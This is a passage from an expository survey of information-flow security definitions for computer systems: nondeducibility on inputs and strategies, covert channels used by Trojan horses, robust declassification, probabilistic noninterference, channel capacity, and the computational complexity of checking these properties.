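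To see why, suppose that a low user follows λ and ends up with a view *v* that rules out some list α of high inputs. The view includes the low user's own inputs, *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ. Now let a different low user enter the same inputs in the same order, ignoring the screen until the end. The run that gave the first user *v* is still possible, because the machine gets the same inputs from both sides and may make the same unpredictable choices. So the second user may also end up with *v*, and can then rule out α too, because which runs contain *v* doesn't depend on why a user entered the inputs.

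This argument shows only that the blind prober *may* get the revealing view. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives an example in which the difference between blind and adaptive probing is large. One of *N* numbered envelopes contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope and, if it contains a number, opens that envelope next, so two openings are always enough. If the attacker opened envelope 3 first and found the number 7, the replay is the fixed list "3, then 7", which finds the bit only when it is in envelope 3 or 7.

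An attacker with a fixed list has to go through the envelopes one by one. Boreale and Pampaloni give the length of this list as *N* − 1, but the bit could be in the remaining envelope, so the attacker must check all *N* to be certain of finding it.

Nondeducibility treats the two attackers alike because each might learn the bit. That possibility is enough to judge the system insecure, but nondeducibility doesn't measure how much work an attack takes.

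### Fewer questions

A guessing game shows how many questions adaptivity can save. The high user enters a whole number from 0 to 15, and the machine then answers questions of the form "is it at least *t*?", for any *t* from 1 to 15. An adaptive low user starts with 8 and halves the remaining range each time, finding the number in four questions. Three would be too few, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible outcomes.

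With a fixed list, the low user needs all 15 questions. Only "is it at least 7?" separates 6 from 7, and each of the other 14 pairs of neighboring numbers also has only one question that separates it. If the list omits any question, the low user can't tell that question's pair apart.

If the secret is 13, the adaptive low user asks about 8, 12, 14 and 13. Here is what a low user learns by asking the same four questions, all chosen in advance.

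| Secret number | Answers for 8, 12, 14, 13 | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | no, no, no, no | 8 |
| 8 to 11 | yes, no, no, no | 4 |
| 12 | yes, yes, no, no | 1 |
| 13 | yes, yes, no, yes | 1 |
| 14 or 15 | yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 |

The list works perfectly when the secret is 13, as the replay argument requires, and also when it is 12. For half of all secrets, it reveals only that the secret is below 8.

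The saving from adaptivity depends on which questions the machine will answer. If the low user could ask for the binary digits of the number, four fixed questions would be enough. Adaptivity also hardly helps in password guessing. Each "no" eliminates only the password just tried, so the attacker learns when to stop but not what to try next. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a set of lecture slides, describes an efficient brute-force attack as adaptive because the attacker should never repeat a guess, but a fixed list with no repeats does just as well.

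*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) applies this kind of analysis to cryptographic devices. A *side channel* is an unintended source of information, such as the time a calculation takes. In the paper's model, the device uses a fixed secret key. The attacker picks a message for the device to process and takes a measurement. For each message, the possible keys fall into groups, where keys in the same group give the same measurement. The attacker therefore learns which group contains the key, and picks the next message to split that group further.

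The result is a tree of decisions, and Köpf and Basin ask how much uncertainty about the key remains, on average, after *n* steps of the best possible tree. Finding that tree by brute force is infeasible. Even in the guessing game, a four-question strategy has to specify a question for each of 15 situations, so there are 15¹⁵ strategies, or more than 400 million billion, compared with 50,625 fixed lists of four questions. Köpf and Basin therefore also use a greedy method, which at each step picks the message that leaves the least uncertainty. Phan, Bang and colleagues (2017) later automated the search for the best attack by deriving constraints on the secret from a program's code and solving an optimization problem over them.

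Köpf and Basin tried their method on simulated circuits with keys of two to eight bits. In a circuit that multiplies integers, the running time depends on how many bits of the key are 1, and it groups the keys the same way whatever the message, so timing another message reveals nothing new. An attacker who learns that an eight-bit key has four 1s still has 70 keys to try. In circuits for finite-field arithmetic, which many encryption schemes use, one timing measurement revealed more than the number of 1s but not the whole key, and a second could reveal the rest.

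Boreale and Pampaloni prove a general limit on how many questions adaptivity can save. If an adaptive strategy asks at most *l* questions, chosen from *k* different ones, then a fixed list that asks each of the *k* questions *l* times, *k* × *l* in total, reveals at least as much on average. This is because the list contains every sequence of questions the strategy might ask, and the order of the questions doesn't matter in their model. If the machine always gives the same answer to the same question, *k* questions are enough. In the guessing game *k* is 15, which is also the number of fixed questions the low user needs.

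They also show that, with no limit on the number of questions, adaptive and fixed questioning can reveal the same maximum amount, which depends only on which secrets some question can tell apart. In their example, an attacker tries to identify one of ten hospital patients in a table by asking for the patient's postal code, age and discharge date. A two-question adaptive strategy, which they don't present as the best one, reveals about 2.45 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a patient. Asking all three questions reveals 2.92 bits, but so does the fixed pair of postal code and age. No strategy can reveal more, because the table contains two pairs of patients who match on all three details.

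These results assume that answering a question doesn't change the machine and that nobody limits the number of questions. Limits are common, and they make adaptivity much more valuable. With 100 envelopes and two openings, the adaptive attacker always finds the secret bit, while a fixed pair of envelopes contains it 2% of the time. A designer who relies on a limit should calculate what the best adaptive attacker can learn within it.

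### A probe that opens a channel

Low inputs can extract answers, but they can also change what the high side sees, which may give a Trojan horse a new opportunity. In the next machine, an invented variation on Wittbold and Johnson's exclusive-or machine, the high user sees the random bit only if the low user asks the machine to show it.

```
repeat forever
    read q from low
    y := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
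    if q = show then show y to high, else show a blank to high
    read a from high
    show y xor a to low
```

Like the original, this machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs because, for any low view and any list of high inputs, some sequence of random bits is consistent with both. This argument does not depend on the low user's commands.

They matter a great deal to a Trojan horse. Suppose it enters the displayed bit, or 0 when the screen is blank.

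| Low command | Random bit | High user sees | High input | Low user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| show | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| show | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hide | 0 | blank | 0 | 0 |
| hide | 1 | blank | 0 | 1 |

After "show", the Trojan horse can make the low user see 0 by copying the displayed bit, or 1 by entering its opposite, so it can send one bit per round. After "hide", both values remain possible whatever the Trojan horse does. The machine fails nondeducibility on strategies because the copying strategy rules out the view "show, then see 1".

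An analyst who assumed a passive low user, one who never sends "show", would find nothing wrong. With "hide" in every round, the machine behaves like the safe one that never displays its bit, and no high strategy excludes any low view. The policy allows the "show" command because it carries information from low to high, but the command also makes the forbidden flow from high to low possible. The two programs don't need to agree on a start time, since the Trojan horse can tell from its own screen when the channel is open.

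A low user can exploit the same channel without any Trojan horse, if an honest high agent reacts in a predictable way. Suppose that the program on the high side treats any bit on its screen as a login challenge. It replies with the exclusive-or of the challenge and the next bit of a secret 128-bit key, and enters 0 if the screen is blank. If the challenge is *y* and the next key bit is *k*, the low user sees

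*y* xor (*y* xor *k*) = *k*.

The low user reads the whole key by sending "show" 128 times. The program isn't designed to pass information to the low user, and its replies remain secret because each one is scrambled with a bit that the low user never sees. As with Alice's discount code, nondeducibility on inputs protects the replies but not the secret they depend on. The low user needs to know how the program responds, but can then trigger that response whenever it is useful.

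The logic of Huang and van der Meyden can add a low agent's own strategy, as well as another agent's, to what the low agent knows. Adding its own strategy is redundant in their encryption example, because the low agent has only one action to choose from. It can matter in other cases because their agents don't remember the past. For example, an agent that faces the "ask" and "invert" machine and has forgotten which command it sent can still work out the secret bit from the screen if it knows that its rule is always to send "ask". An agent whose view records all its own inputs gains nothing in this way.

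### Every low strategy at once

Nondeducibility on strategies protects against every low strategy, even though its definition compares only high strategies. Recall that *V*(π) is the set of low views that occur in runs consistent with the high strategy π. These runs include every list of low inputs, because π restricts only the high side. Let *V*(π, λ) be the subset of *V*(π) that occurs when the low side also follows the strategy λ.

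A low strategy depends on nothing but the low view. Anyone who has a complete low view can therefore check, input by input, whether the low user was following λ. It follows that

*V*(π, λ) = the views in *V*(π) whose inputs agree with λ.

If two high strategies allow the same low views, so that *V*(π₁) = *V*(π₂), then picking out the views that agree with λ gives the same result for both:

*V*(π₁, λ) = *V*(π₂, λ) for every low strategy λ.

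So on a machine that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, no way of probing lets the low user tell one high strategy from another. Conversely, if some view *v* belongs to *V*(π₁) but not to *V*(π₂), a low user who enters the inputs in *v* as a fixed list may see *v* under π₁ but never under π₂. An analyst therefore needs to consider every high strategy but only fixed lists of low inputs. Coin tosses don't help the low user either, because each outcome selects a low strategy that the argument already covers.

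The two sides differ because the low view contains everything a low strategy could have depended on, but not what the high side saw. Any low strategy would therefore have behaved identically in two runs with the same low view. A copying Trojan horse, however, can enter different bits in two such runs, which is why an analysis based on fixed lists of high inputs missed the original attack.

The guarantee covers only the inputs the analyst has included. If the real machine accepts an undocumented maintenance command, views containing that command are missing from *V*, and the proof doesn't apply to anyone who discovers the command.

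### Rewinding the machine

Some probes don't fit into a single run at all. Here is another invented machine, which answers one question and then ignores all further input:

```
read s from high
p := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
read q from low
if q = 0 then show s xor p to low, else show p to low
stop
```

The secret bit *s* and the random bit *p* can take four pairs of values.

| *s* | *p* | Answer to question 0 | Answer to question 1 |
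|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either answer alone is compatible with both values of *s*. The machine shows the high user nothing, so high strategies amount to fixed lists of inputs, and the machine satisfies both kinds of nondeducibility. But anyone who gets both answers for the same *p* knows *s*, which is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ.

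An attacker could get both answers by running the program in a virtual machine, saving its state after it has drawn *p*, asking question 0, restoring the saved state and asking question 1. The definitions don't cover this attack because they apply to one run at a time, and no run of the machine contains both answers. Restarting the program from the beginning wouldn't work, because it would draw a new *p* and the two answers together would be compatible with either value of *s*.

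An analyst worried about rewinding can model it as a low input. The sequence "question 0, rewind, question 1" is then part of one longer run whose low view contains both answers, so the machine fails nondeducibility on inputs. Köpf and Basin's model similarly treats a whole series of measurements on the same key as a single attack. This matters because, as Bultan's slides point out, measuring the leak from one execution doesn't show what an attacker learns by running the program many times. When the answers are noisy, repeating a question can also build up statistical evidence, which is a separate problem.

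### Attackers who change what a system releases

Probing is also dangerous on systems that use *declassification*, the deliberate release of secret information. These systems fail nondeducibility even when they work correctly, so the definition can't distinguish a planned release from one that an attacker has enlarged. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a property that can distinguish them, calling declassification *robust* if attackers have no influence over it.

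Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the idea with a one-line program, which in words reads:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret, while *x* and *y* are public. An attacker who can change *x* decides whether the program releases anything, and one who can change *z*, perhaps by copying another secret into it, decides what the program releases. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust. Whether a program is robust depends on which data and code the attacker can alter, so Myers and colleagues label each item as trusted or untrusted.

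Roughly, the formal condition is that if two secrets *s* and *s′* look the same to the attacker under some attack *a*, they must also look the same under any other attack *a′*. An attacker who interferes with the system therefore learns no more than one who only watches. (Myers and colleagues' own sentence swaps these two attackers, which would make it true of almost any system.) If the condition holds, it is enough to check what the system releases when nobody interferes.

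The machine with the "show" command fails this test if the high strategy counts as the secret. All high strategies look the same to a low user who always sends "hide", but a low user who sends "show" can tell some of them apart. By contrast, a payroll program that publishes the average of ten salaries is robust as long as outsiders can't alter the salaries or the code. If an outsider could set nine of the salaries to zero, the published average would be a tenth of the remaining salary.

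Robustness doesn't show that a release is wise. A program that always publishes every secret is robust, because no attacker can make it reveal any more. Myers and colleagues say that robustness isn't a complete answer.

Robustness is also too strict for many useful systems. A password check fails, because a guess of 5678 distinguishes the passwords 5678 and 9999, while a guess of 1234 doesn't. Myers and colleagues therefore add an *endorsement* operation, which lets a programmer declare that the system may treat specific untrusted data as trusted. The resulting weaker property, *qualified robustness*, lets untrusted data have a limited influence on what the system releases, but someone still has to judge whether each endorsement is safe.

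### Leaks that help an attacker

Nondeducibility counts every deduction as a failure, whether or not the low side can act on it. In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016) propose judging a leak by what it enables an attacker to do. Their example is a bank that asked telephone customers for their mother's maiden name. A customer who mentions that name on her blog enables a stranger to change her passwords and empty her account. If she mentions her grandmother's maiden name instead, the stranger probably can't do anything with it, so the names alone don't show which disclosure is dangerous.

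In their definition, a system has a goal, such as keeping strangers out of the account, and is *effectively secure* if the low side has no strategy that is certain to defeat that goal. They assume that the attacker remembers everything and wants whatever the system is meant to prevent, because designers seldom know what real attackers want. In their model of the bank, both blog posts violate noninterference, but only the one about the mother gives the low side a winning strategy, which is to read the blog and give the bank the name it contains.

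An attacker may also succeed because a procedure is badly designed, without learning any secret. If the bank let callers try one name after another, an impostor could get in without reading the blog. To separate such faults from leaks, Jamroga and Tabatabaei compare the system with an idealized version in which the same actions have the same effects, but the low side's observations are blurred just enough to satisfy noninterference. They prove that exactly one such version always exists. Information flow is at fault only if the low side can defeat the goal in the real system but not in the idealized one.

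Jamroga and Tabatabaei point out that a low agent may need to take "diagnostic" actions, whose only purpose is to find out what the high side has done, and that these can interfere with what the agent is trying to achieve. Under nondeducibility, a view that rules out a high input counts as a leak even if the low user had to give up any chance of using the information in order to obtain it.

Effective security is a more sensible test for a password check, which always fails nondeducibility. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses at a four-digit code, a thief has no strategy that is certain to find the code, so the machine is effectively secure. But because effective security only rules out strategies that are certain to succeed, a machine with four possible codes and three guesses would also pass, even though a thief would get in three times out of four if the codes were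 equally likely. To tell these two machines apart, an analyst has to consider how likely each outcome is as well as which outcomes are possible.

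## What can still leak when nondeducibility on strategies holds?

Nondeducibility on strategies depends only on which low views are possible, so it can't distinguish a leak that almost always succeeds from one that almost never does. A machine can therefore satisfy it and still leave the low side almost certain of a secret, even when none of the property's other gaps apply. Those gaps include keys that the machine generates itself, choices that an implementer settles later, and attackers who can rewind the machine.

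### A word that nearly always arrives

Halpern and O'Neill give an example with two people at separate terminals. Bob, on the high side, types a word from a language of *n* words, and the system sends it to Alice on the low side. With probability 1 − *e*, Alice sees the word Bob typed. With probability *e*, a cosmic ray strikes during transmission, and Alice sees a random word from the language, which may be Bob's. Bob learns nothing about what Alice sees.

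Suppose that Bob is equally likely to type any word. Once Alice has seen the word *x*,

*p*(Bob typed *x* | Alice sees *x*) = 1 − *e* + *e*/*n*.

The term *e*/*n* is the probability that the ray strikes and the random word is Bob's anyway. With 1,000 words and *e* = 0.01, Alice's probability for *x* rises from 0.001 to 0.99001. Each of the other 999 words still has a probability of 0.00001, so she can't rule any of them out.

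This system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. Bob sees nothing before he types, so in a single round each strategy is just a choice of word. Whichever word he chooses, the ray may strike and put any of the 1,000 words on Alice's screen, so *V*(π) is the same for every π. The same is true over many rounds, because the ray may strike every time and produce any sequence of words. The system fails only if *e* is exactly 0, so it passes even if the ray strikes only once in a billion transmissions.

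A Trojan horse at Bob's terminal can remove most of the remaining doubt by typing the same word again. Alice sees "apple" with probability 0.99001 if the Trojan horse types "apple", and with probability 0.00001 if it types "pear". Each time Alice sees "apple", the odds that the Trojan horse typed "apple" rather than "pear", or any other single word, rise by a factor of 99,001.

| Times Alice has seen "apple", and nothing else | Probability that the word is not "apple" |
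|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 |
| 1 | about 1 in 100 |
| 2 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | about 1 in a trillion |

If two rounds show different words, Alice can wait until some word has appeared twice. This takes barely more than two rounds on average and gives her the wrong word about three times in ten million. The system still satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, however many times the Trojan horse repeats the word.

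Halpern and O'Neill suggest, among other things, a scale with three degrees of likelihood: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and possible and likely. This would catch the leak in this example, since "apple" is likely under one strategy and very unlikely under another. It would miss a system in which the high side can only shift the chance of a low output from 49% to 51%, although a Trojan horse can turn that difference into near certainty with enough repetition.

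### Equal probabilities for every strategy

Gray and Syverson compare exact probabilities. In their model, a high strategy π gives a probability for each next high input, based on what has happened so far, and a low strategy λ does the same for low inputs, based on the low view. The machine makes its own random choices with known probabilities. At each tick, the high input, the low input and the machine's choice are independent given the past, so multiplying their probabilities across the ticks of a run gives the probability of that run. Adding up the probabilities of all runs that share a low view *v* gives *p*(*v* | π, λ), the probability of that view when the two sides follow those strategies.

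The machine satisfies *probabilistic noninterference* if

*p*(*v* | π₁, λ) = *p*(*v* | π₂, λ)

for every low view *v*, every low strategy λ and all high strategies π₁ and π₂. Bob's terminal fails, because the probability that Alice sees "apple" is 0.99001 under one strategy and 0.00001 under another. The original exclusive-or machine fails as well, because the high user controls the low screen.

The repaired exclusive-or machine, which shows the random bit only after the high user's input, satisfies probabilistic noninterference if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because each low view of *n* rounds then has probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the high user does. But if the bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the low user sees mostly 0s when the high user always enters 0, and mostly 1s when the high user always enters 1. This biased machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, because every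 low view is still possible, but it fails probabilistic noninterference.

Any machine that satisfies probabilistic noninterference also satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, provided that everything the analyst counts as possible has positive probability. A view that can occur under one high strategy then has the same positive probability under every other high strategy.

Although the condition allows high strategies to toss coins, an analyst only needs to check the strategies that don't. A high strategy that tosses coins amounts to a random choice among those strategies, so the probability of a low view under it is a weighted average of the probabilities under them. If these probabilities are all equal, the average has the same value.

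Gray and Syverson assume, as a worst case, that the high side can see everything on the low channels. This assumption doesn't change which machines satisfy nondeducibility on strategies, because in every run that produces a particular low view *v*, a Trojan horse that reads the low screen behaves exactly like one with *v* written into it beforehand.

Gray and Syverson state the same requirement in terms of knowledge. The low side must know the probability of each output before receiving it. On the repaired machine with a fair bit, the low user knows that the next bit has an even chance of being 0. Alice, however, doesn't know whether "apple" will appear with probability 0.99001 or 0.00001, because that depends on Bob. This version concerns only the next output, but they prove that it is equivalent to the condition on whole views.

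They also answer the objection that nobody would use a system whose outputs they could predict this well. The definition counts all low-level users together as the low side. A clerk who queries an unclassified database doesn't know the answer in advance, but some other low user entered it.

### What counts as evidence

The figure of 0.99001 for Bob's word assumed that he was equally likely to type any word. Halpern and O'Neill point out that such an assumption is often unjustified, since a teenager and an adult choose different words, and so do people discussing a film and people discussing engineering. Assigning probabilities to a Trojan horse's strategies is even harder to justify, because nobody knows how likely its author is to pick one over another. Probabilistic noninterference doesn't need these probabilities, because it only compares how likely a view is under each strategy.

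Halpern and O'Neill connect this to evidence in statistics. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. That result is certain with a double-headed coin and has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ with a fair one, so it is strong evidence for the double-headed coin. But the probability that the coin is double-headed also depends on how rare such coins are. An observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses is not evidence for either one over the other.

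Here the hypotheses are the high strategies. Halpern and O'Neill prove that a system satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly when the low side obtains no evidence about which strategy the high side is following. This is close to a restatement of the definition. The more informative part of their theorem adds a third equivalent condition: whatever probabilities an observer gives the high strategies beforehand, no low view changes them. Bayes' rule shows why. If *p*(π) is the observer's starting probability for π, then after seeing *v* it becomes

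*p*(π | *v*, λ) = *p*(*v* | π, λ) *p*(π) / Σ *p*(*v* | π′, λ) *p*(π′),

where the sum runs over all high strategies π′. If *p*(*v* | π, λ) is the same for every strategy, it cancels and leaves *p*(π). If it differs between two strategies that the observer considers possible, their relative odds change.

The theorem assumes that the high side chooses its strategy independently of the low side. An attacker who writes both programs breaks this assumption, since they can build a good deal of information about the high program into the low program from the start. But none of that information came through the machine. The machine must not reveal the contents of a secret file that the high program reads later, which did not come from the attacker.

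Evidence is a better test than the observer's final probability, as a rare word shows. Suppose that Bob types "zeugma" only one time in a million. If Alice sees "zeugma" once, the evidence favours it over any other word by 99,001 to 1, the same ratio as for "apple", but her probability that he typed it is only about 9%. An analyst who looked at that 9% might think the system fairly safe. If Bob's terminal sends the same word again and it arrives unchanged, Alice's probability rises to 99.99%.

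### How much gets through

Probabilistic noninterference is still a yes-or-no test. Gray and Syverson call it an ideal because real systems are too complex to meet it and still function. Their encryption box, which is the exclusive-or machine with the random bit hidden from everyone, fails whether that bit is 0 in 51% of cases or in 90%, although the leak is far worse at 90%.

Information theory can measure the difference. The *mutual information* between what the high side sends and what the low side sees is the average reduction, in bits, in the low side's uncertainty about what was sent. The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying how often it uses each signal. For the box with the 90% bit, the capacity is 0.53 bits per round, so a Trojan horse with a good error-correcting code needs about 240 rounds to send a 128-bit key. With the 51%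 bit, it needs about 440,000 rounds.

When a machine shows the high side something, the capacity calculation has to use strategies as the signals. If it used only fixed inputs, it would give the original exclusive-or machine a capacity of zero instead of one bit per round.

Wittbold and Johnson used information theory in the paper that introduced nondeducibility on strategies. Halpern and O'Neill cite this paper when they suggest limiting mutual information instead of requiring it to be zero. According to Moskowitz (1990), Wittbold and Johnson also analysed competition for shared resources as a source of noise. Moskowitz's paper, *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel*, works through its own case.

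In Moskowitz's example, a low user sends the system a query. The high side signals a 0 by leaving the system alone, so the reply takes one tick, or a 1 by interfering, so it takes two. The low user sends a query every two ticks, and without noise the channel carries half a bit per tick. Noise comes from other people's programs, which add a random delay to the reply. The low user reads a 0 if the reply arrives within two ticks, and otherwise cancels the query and reads a 1. The low user always reads a 1 correctly, but misreads a 0 as a 1 if the added delay is more than one tick.

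By Moskowitz's formulas, an average extra delay of one tick corrupts 37% of the 0s and cuts the capacity from 0.5 to 0.22 bits per tick. An average of ten ticks corrupts 90% of the 0s and leaves 0.026 bits per tick. The capacity is therefore highest at night, when few people are using the machine. Moskowitz suggests that operators could add work when the machine is quiet, though this would reduce performance. The Trojan horse gains little by adjusting its mix of 0s and 1s to the delay. When the extra delay averages one tick, using them equally often gives 0.21 of the possible 0.22 bits per tick.

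This timing channel violates nondeducibility on strategies no matter how busy the machine is, because a prompt reply never occurs when the high side interferes. Bob's terminal satisfies the property, even though it carries far more information.

| System | Capacity in bits per round | Nondeducibility on strategies | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption box, fair bit | 0 | passes | passes |
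| Encryption box, bit is 0 on 51% of occasions | 0.0003 | passes | fails |
| Timing channel, average extra delay of ten ticks (one query per round) | 0.05 | fails | fails |
| Encryption box, bit is 0 on 90% of occasions | 0.53 | passes | fails |
| Original exclusive-or machine, fair bit | 1 | fails | fails |
| Bob's terminal, 1,000 words and *e* = 0.01 | 9.8 | passes | fails |

Whether a channel passes nondeducibility on strategies is unrelated to how much it leaks. The channel that leaks the most in the table passes, and one of those that leak the least fails.

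Lowe (2004) instead measures capacity by counting how many behaviours of the high user the low user can distinguish. If there are *k*, the high user can send any one of *k* messages, or log₂ *k* bits. On the original exclusive-or machine, the low user can distinguish 2ⁿ messages after *n* rounds, which again gives one bit per round. But a count based only on which views are possible would show no leak in Bob's terminal, where every strategy allows the same views.

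Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be zero even when a machine leaks an entire secret. For example, a machine that shows the low user one 128-bit key and then stays blank forever has a capacity of zero, because those 128 bits are averaged over more and more rounds. For a secret that short, the total leak matters more than the rate.

### Observers with limited computing power

All of these definitions assume that the low side can work out everything that follows from what it sees. Gray and Syverson state this assumption and allow attackers unlimited computing power, so that their guarantee doesn't depend on some problem being hard to solve. As a result, most of the encryption that people use fails these definitions.

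Suppose the encryption box draws a random 128-bit key and stretches it, by a standard method, into 1,000 bits to hide a 1,000-bit message. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so each message can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible low views. The strategy "send this message" therefore excludes nearly all of them, and the box fails nondeducibility on strategies. To exploit this, though, the low user would have to try the keys, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

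Halpern and O'Neill propose replacing knowledge in their definition with *algorithmic knowledge*, which covers only what an agent can compute. They argue that it doesn't matter if an agent with unbounded resources could decrypt a message when a real agent can't. A box with a good cipher would then count as secure as long as nobody finds a faster attack.

Limits on the low user's computing power give less protection when a high program is cooperating with the low side. Suppose a machine applies a fixed, publicly known function *f* to each high input and shows the result to the low user, and *f* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If an honest high user enters long random keys, the low user can't recover them. But a Trojan horse can agree with a low program on two inputs, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. The low program computes *f* for both and checks which result is on the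 screen. The 128-bit key box resists this because neither program knows its key, so the Trojan horse can't predict how any message will appear on the low screen. A definition for limited observers therefore still has to compare high strategies, including those designed to be easy to decode.

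## Can these properties be checked, and do they survive when systems are combined?

Cassez and colleagues prove that a computer can decide whether a finite machine with a shared clock satisfies either kind of nondeducibility, and they work out how the computation required grows with the size of the machine. An analyst can't check this by listing all the machine's runs, let alone all the strategies that someone might use on it, because even a machine with a few states can run forever.

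Checking nondeducibility on inputs is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that stays below a fixed power of the input's size, however long the calculation takes. Checking nondeducibility on strategies is *EXPSPACE-complete*. EXPSPACE is defined the same way, except that the memory can grow exponentially with the input's size. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, because every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A third property, *restrictiveness*, is stricter than both kinds of nondeducibility but can be checked in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's size.

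### Searching for a missing run

A machine fails nondeducibility on inputs if some possible low view never occurs with some list α of high inputs. The search for such a pair builds the view and the list together, one tick at a time. It keeps track of two things:

- a single state *s*, reached by an ordinary run that produces the low view, which guarantees that the view is possible
- the set *T* of all states the machine could be in if the low view were the same but the high inputs were α.

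At each tick, the search picks a move for *s*, which gives the next low input and what the low user sees next, and picks the next input in α. It then follows every transition out of *T* with those two inputs and keeps only the states in which the low user sees the same thing as after the move for *s*. If *T* becomes empty, no run has both the low view and α, so the machine fails the check.

In a single round of the exclusive-or machine, the high user sees a random bit and enters another, and the low user sees the exclusive-or of the two. The machine is in state D0 or D1 after displaying 0 or 1 to the high user, and in state L0 or L1 after the low user sees 0 or 1. After the display, *T* is {D0, D1}. If the low user is to see 1 and the next input in α is 0, the search drops D0 because it would lead to L0. D1 leads to L1, so *T* becomes {L1}. The other combinations also leave one state each,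 so *T* never becomes empty and the machine passes.

The search doesn't need to store the path it took to each *s* and *T*. A machine with *n* states has at most *n* × 2ⁿ such pairs, so if it fails, it fails on some view no longer than that. With 50 states there could be about 56 million billion pairs, but storing *T* takes only 50 bits, one for each state. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, although the search may take a very long time.

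### Searching for a strategy

A test of nondeducibility on strategies searches for a possible low view β and a high strategy that excludes it. The high side's *knowledge set* contains the states the machine might be in, given what the high side has seen and done, if the low view has matched β so far. Cassez and colleagues prove that if any strategy excludes β, then so does one that chooses its inputs using only the time and the current knowledge set. Two high users with the same knowledge set at the same tick can therefore follow the same plan from then on, even if they have seen different things.

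What the high side sees depends on the machine's unpredictable choices, and the strategy must work for all of them. The search therefore tracks a collection of knowledge sets, one for each thing the high side might have seen. At each tick, it chooses a high input for every set, then divides each set according to what the high side might see next. It separately tracks the set *U* of states that fit β under any high inputs at all. *U* must never become empty, since β has to be possible. The machine fails if the search reaches a point where every set in the collection is empty.

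The search finds the copying strategy on the exclusive-or machine in two steps. Here β is the view in which the low user ends up seeing 1.

| Moment | *U* | Non-empty knowledge sets |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {start} | {start} |
| High user has seen the bit | {D0, D1} | {D0} and {D1} |
| High user has copied the bit | {L1} | none |

In the search on inputs, D0 and D1 were in the same set and had to receive the same high input. Here they are in separate sets, so the search can assign 0 to one and 1 to the other.

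This freedom is why the check can take so much memory. A machine with *n* states has 2ⁿ possible knowledge sets, so recording which of them are in the collection can take 2ⁿ bits. For a machine with 50 states, which is tiny by engineering standards, that is about 140 terabytes, compared with 50 bits for *T*. Many machines will need far less than this worst case.

### Why there is no general shortcut

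To show that this much computation is unavoidable, Cassez and colleagues translate known hard problems into questions about secrecy. For nondeducibility on inputs, the problem is whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every word. In the machine they build, the high user makes a single choice between two options at the start. After one choice, the machine can produce every low view. After the other, it runs the automaton on whatever the low user types and shows a 1 only if the automaton accepts. If the automaton rejects some word, a low user who types that word and sees a 1 knows which choice the high user made. Since the high user does nothing else, all the difficulty lies in finding a word that the automaton rejects.

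The proof for strategies uses a game called BLIND-PEEK, which John Reif had shown to be EXPSPACE-complete. Two players slide plates in and out of a box. The plates have holes, and a player wins by lining up a set of holes so that you can see through the box. Player 1 can't see the positions of player 2's plates. The problem is to decide whether player 1 has a list of moves that is certain to win.

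With *n* plates the game has 2ⁿ positions, too many for a small machine to store. The machine in the proof instead picks one plate unpredictably, hides the choice from both users, and tracks only that plate. The low user types player 1's moves. The high user sees both players' moves, so they know the full position and can claim that a particular hole is open all the way through. The machine checks the claim against its one plate. A true claim passes whichever plate the machine picked, which rules out one possible observation on the low user's screen. That observation remains possible if the claim is false, because the check then fails for at least one plate. The high side can therefore exclude a low view exactly when player 1 can force a win.

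EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, so no algorithm can check nondeducibility on strategies in general within the polynomial space that suffices for nondeducibility on inputs. This gap disappears in asynchronous systems, where the two properties are equivalent and checking either is PSPACE-complete. Checking is undecidable for some richer models. Cassez and colleagues cite proofs of this for information-flow properties in systems with an unlimited stack, and for basic noninterference in systems that measure time continuously.

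### Checking one step at a time

Restrictiveness avoids these searches because it puts a condition on single steps instead of whole runs. Daryl McCullough introduced it. Cassez and colleagues define a version for clocked machines through an *unwinding relation*, a symmetric relation ~ between states that meets three conditions:

1. The starting state is related to itself.
2. If *s* ~ *t*, the low user sees the same thing in *s* and *t*.
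3. If *s* ~ *t*, and the machine can go from *s* to *s′* on high input *a* and low input *b*, then for every high input *a′* it can go from *t* to some *t′* on *a′* and *b*, with *s′* ~ *t′*.

Roughly, a machine is restrictive if there is a relation between its states such that related states look alike to the low user and continue to look alike whatever the high user enters.

Restrictiveness implies nondeducibility on strategies. Given any run with low view *v* and any high strategy π, we can build a second run from the same starting state. At each tick, let *a* be the high input in the original run, and *a′* the input that π gives for what the high side has seen in the second run. By the third condition, the second run can move on input *a′* to a state related to the original's next state, and by the second condition the low user sees the same thing in both runs. The second run is therefore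 consistent with π and has low view *v*, so π doesn't exclude *v*.

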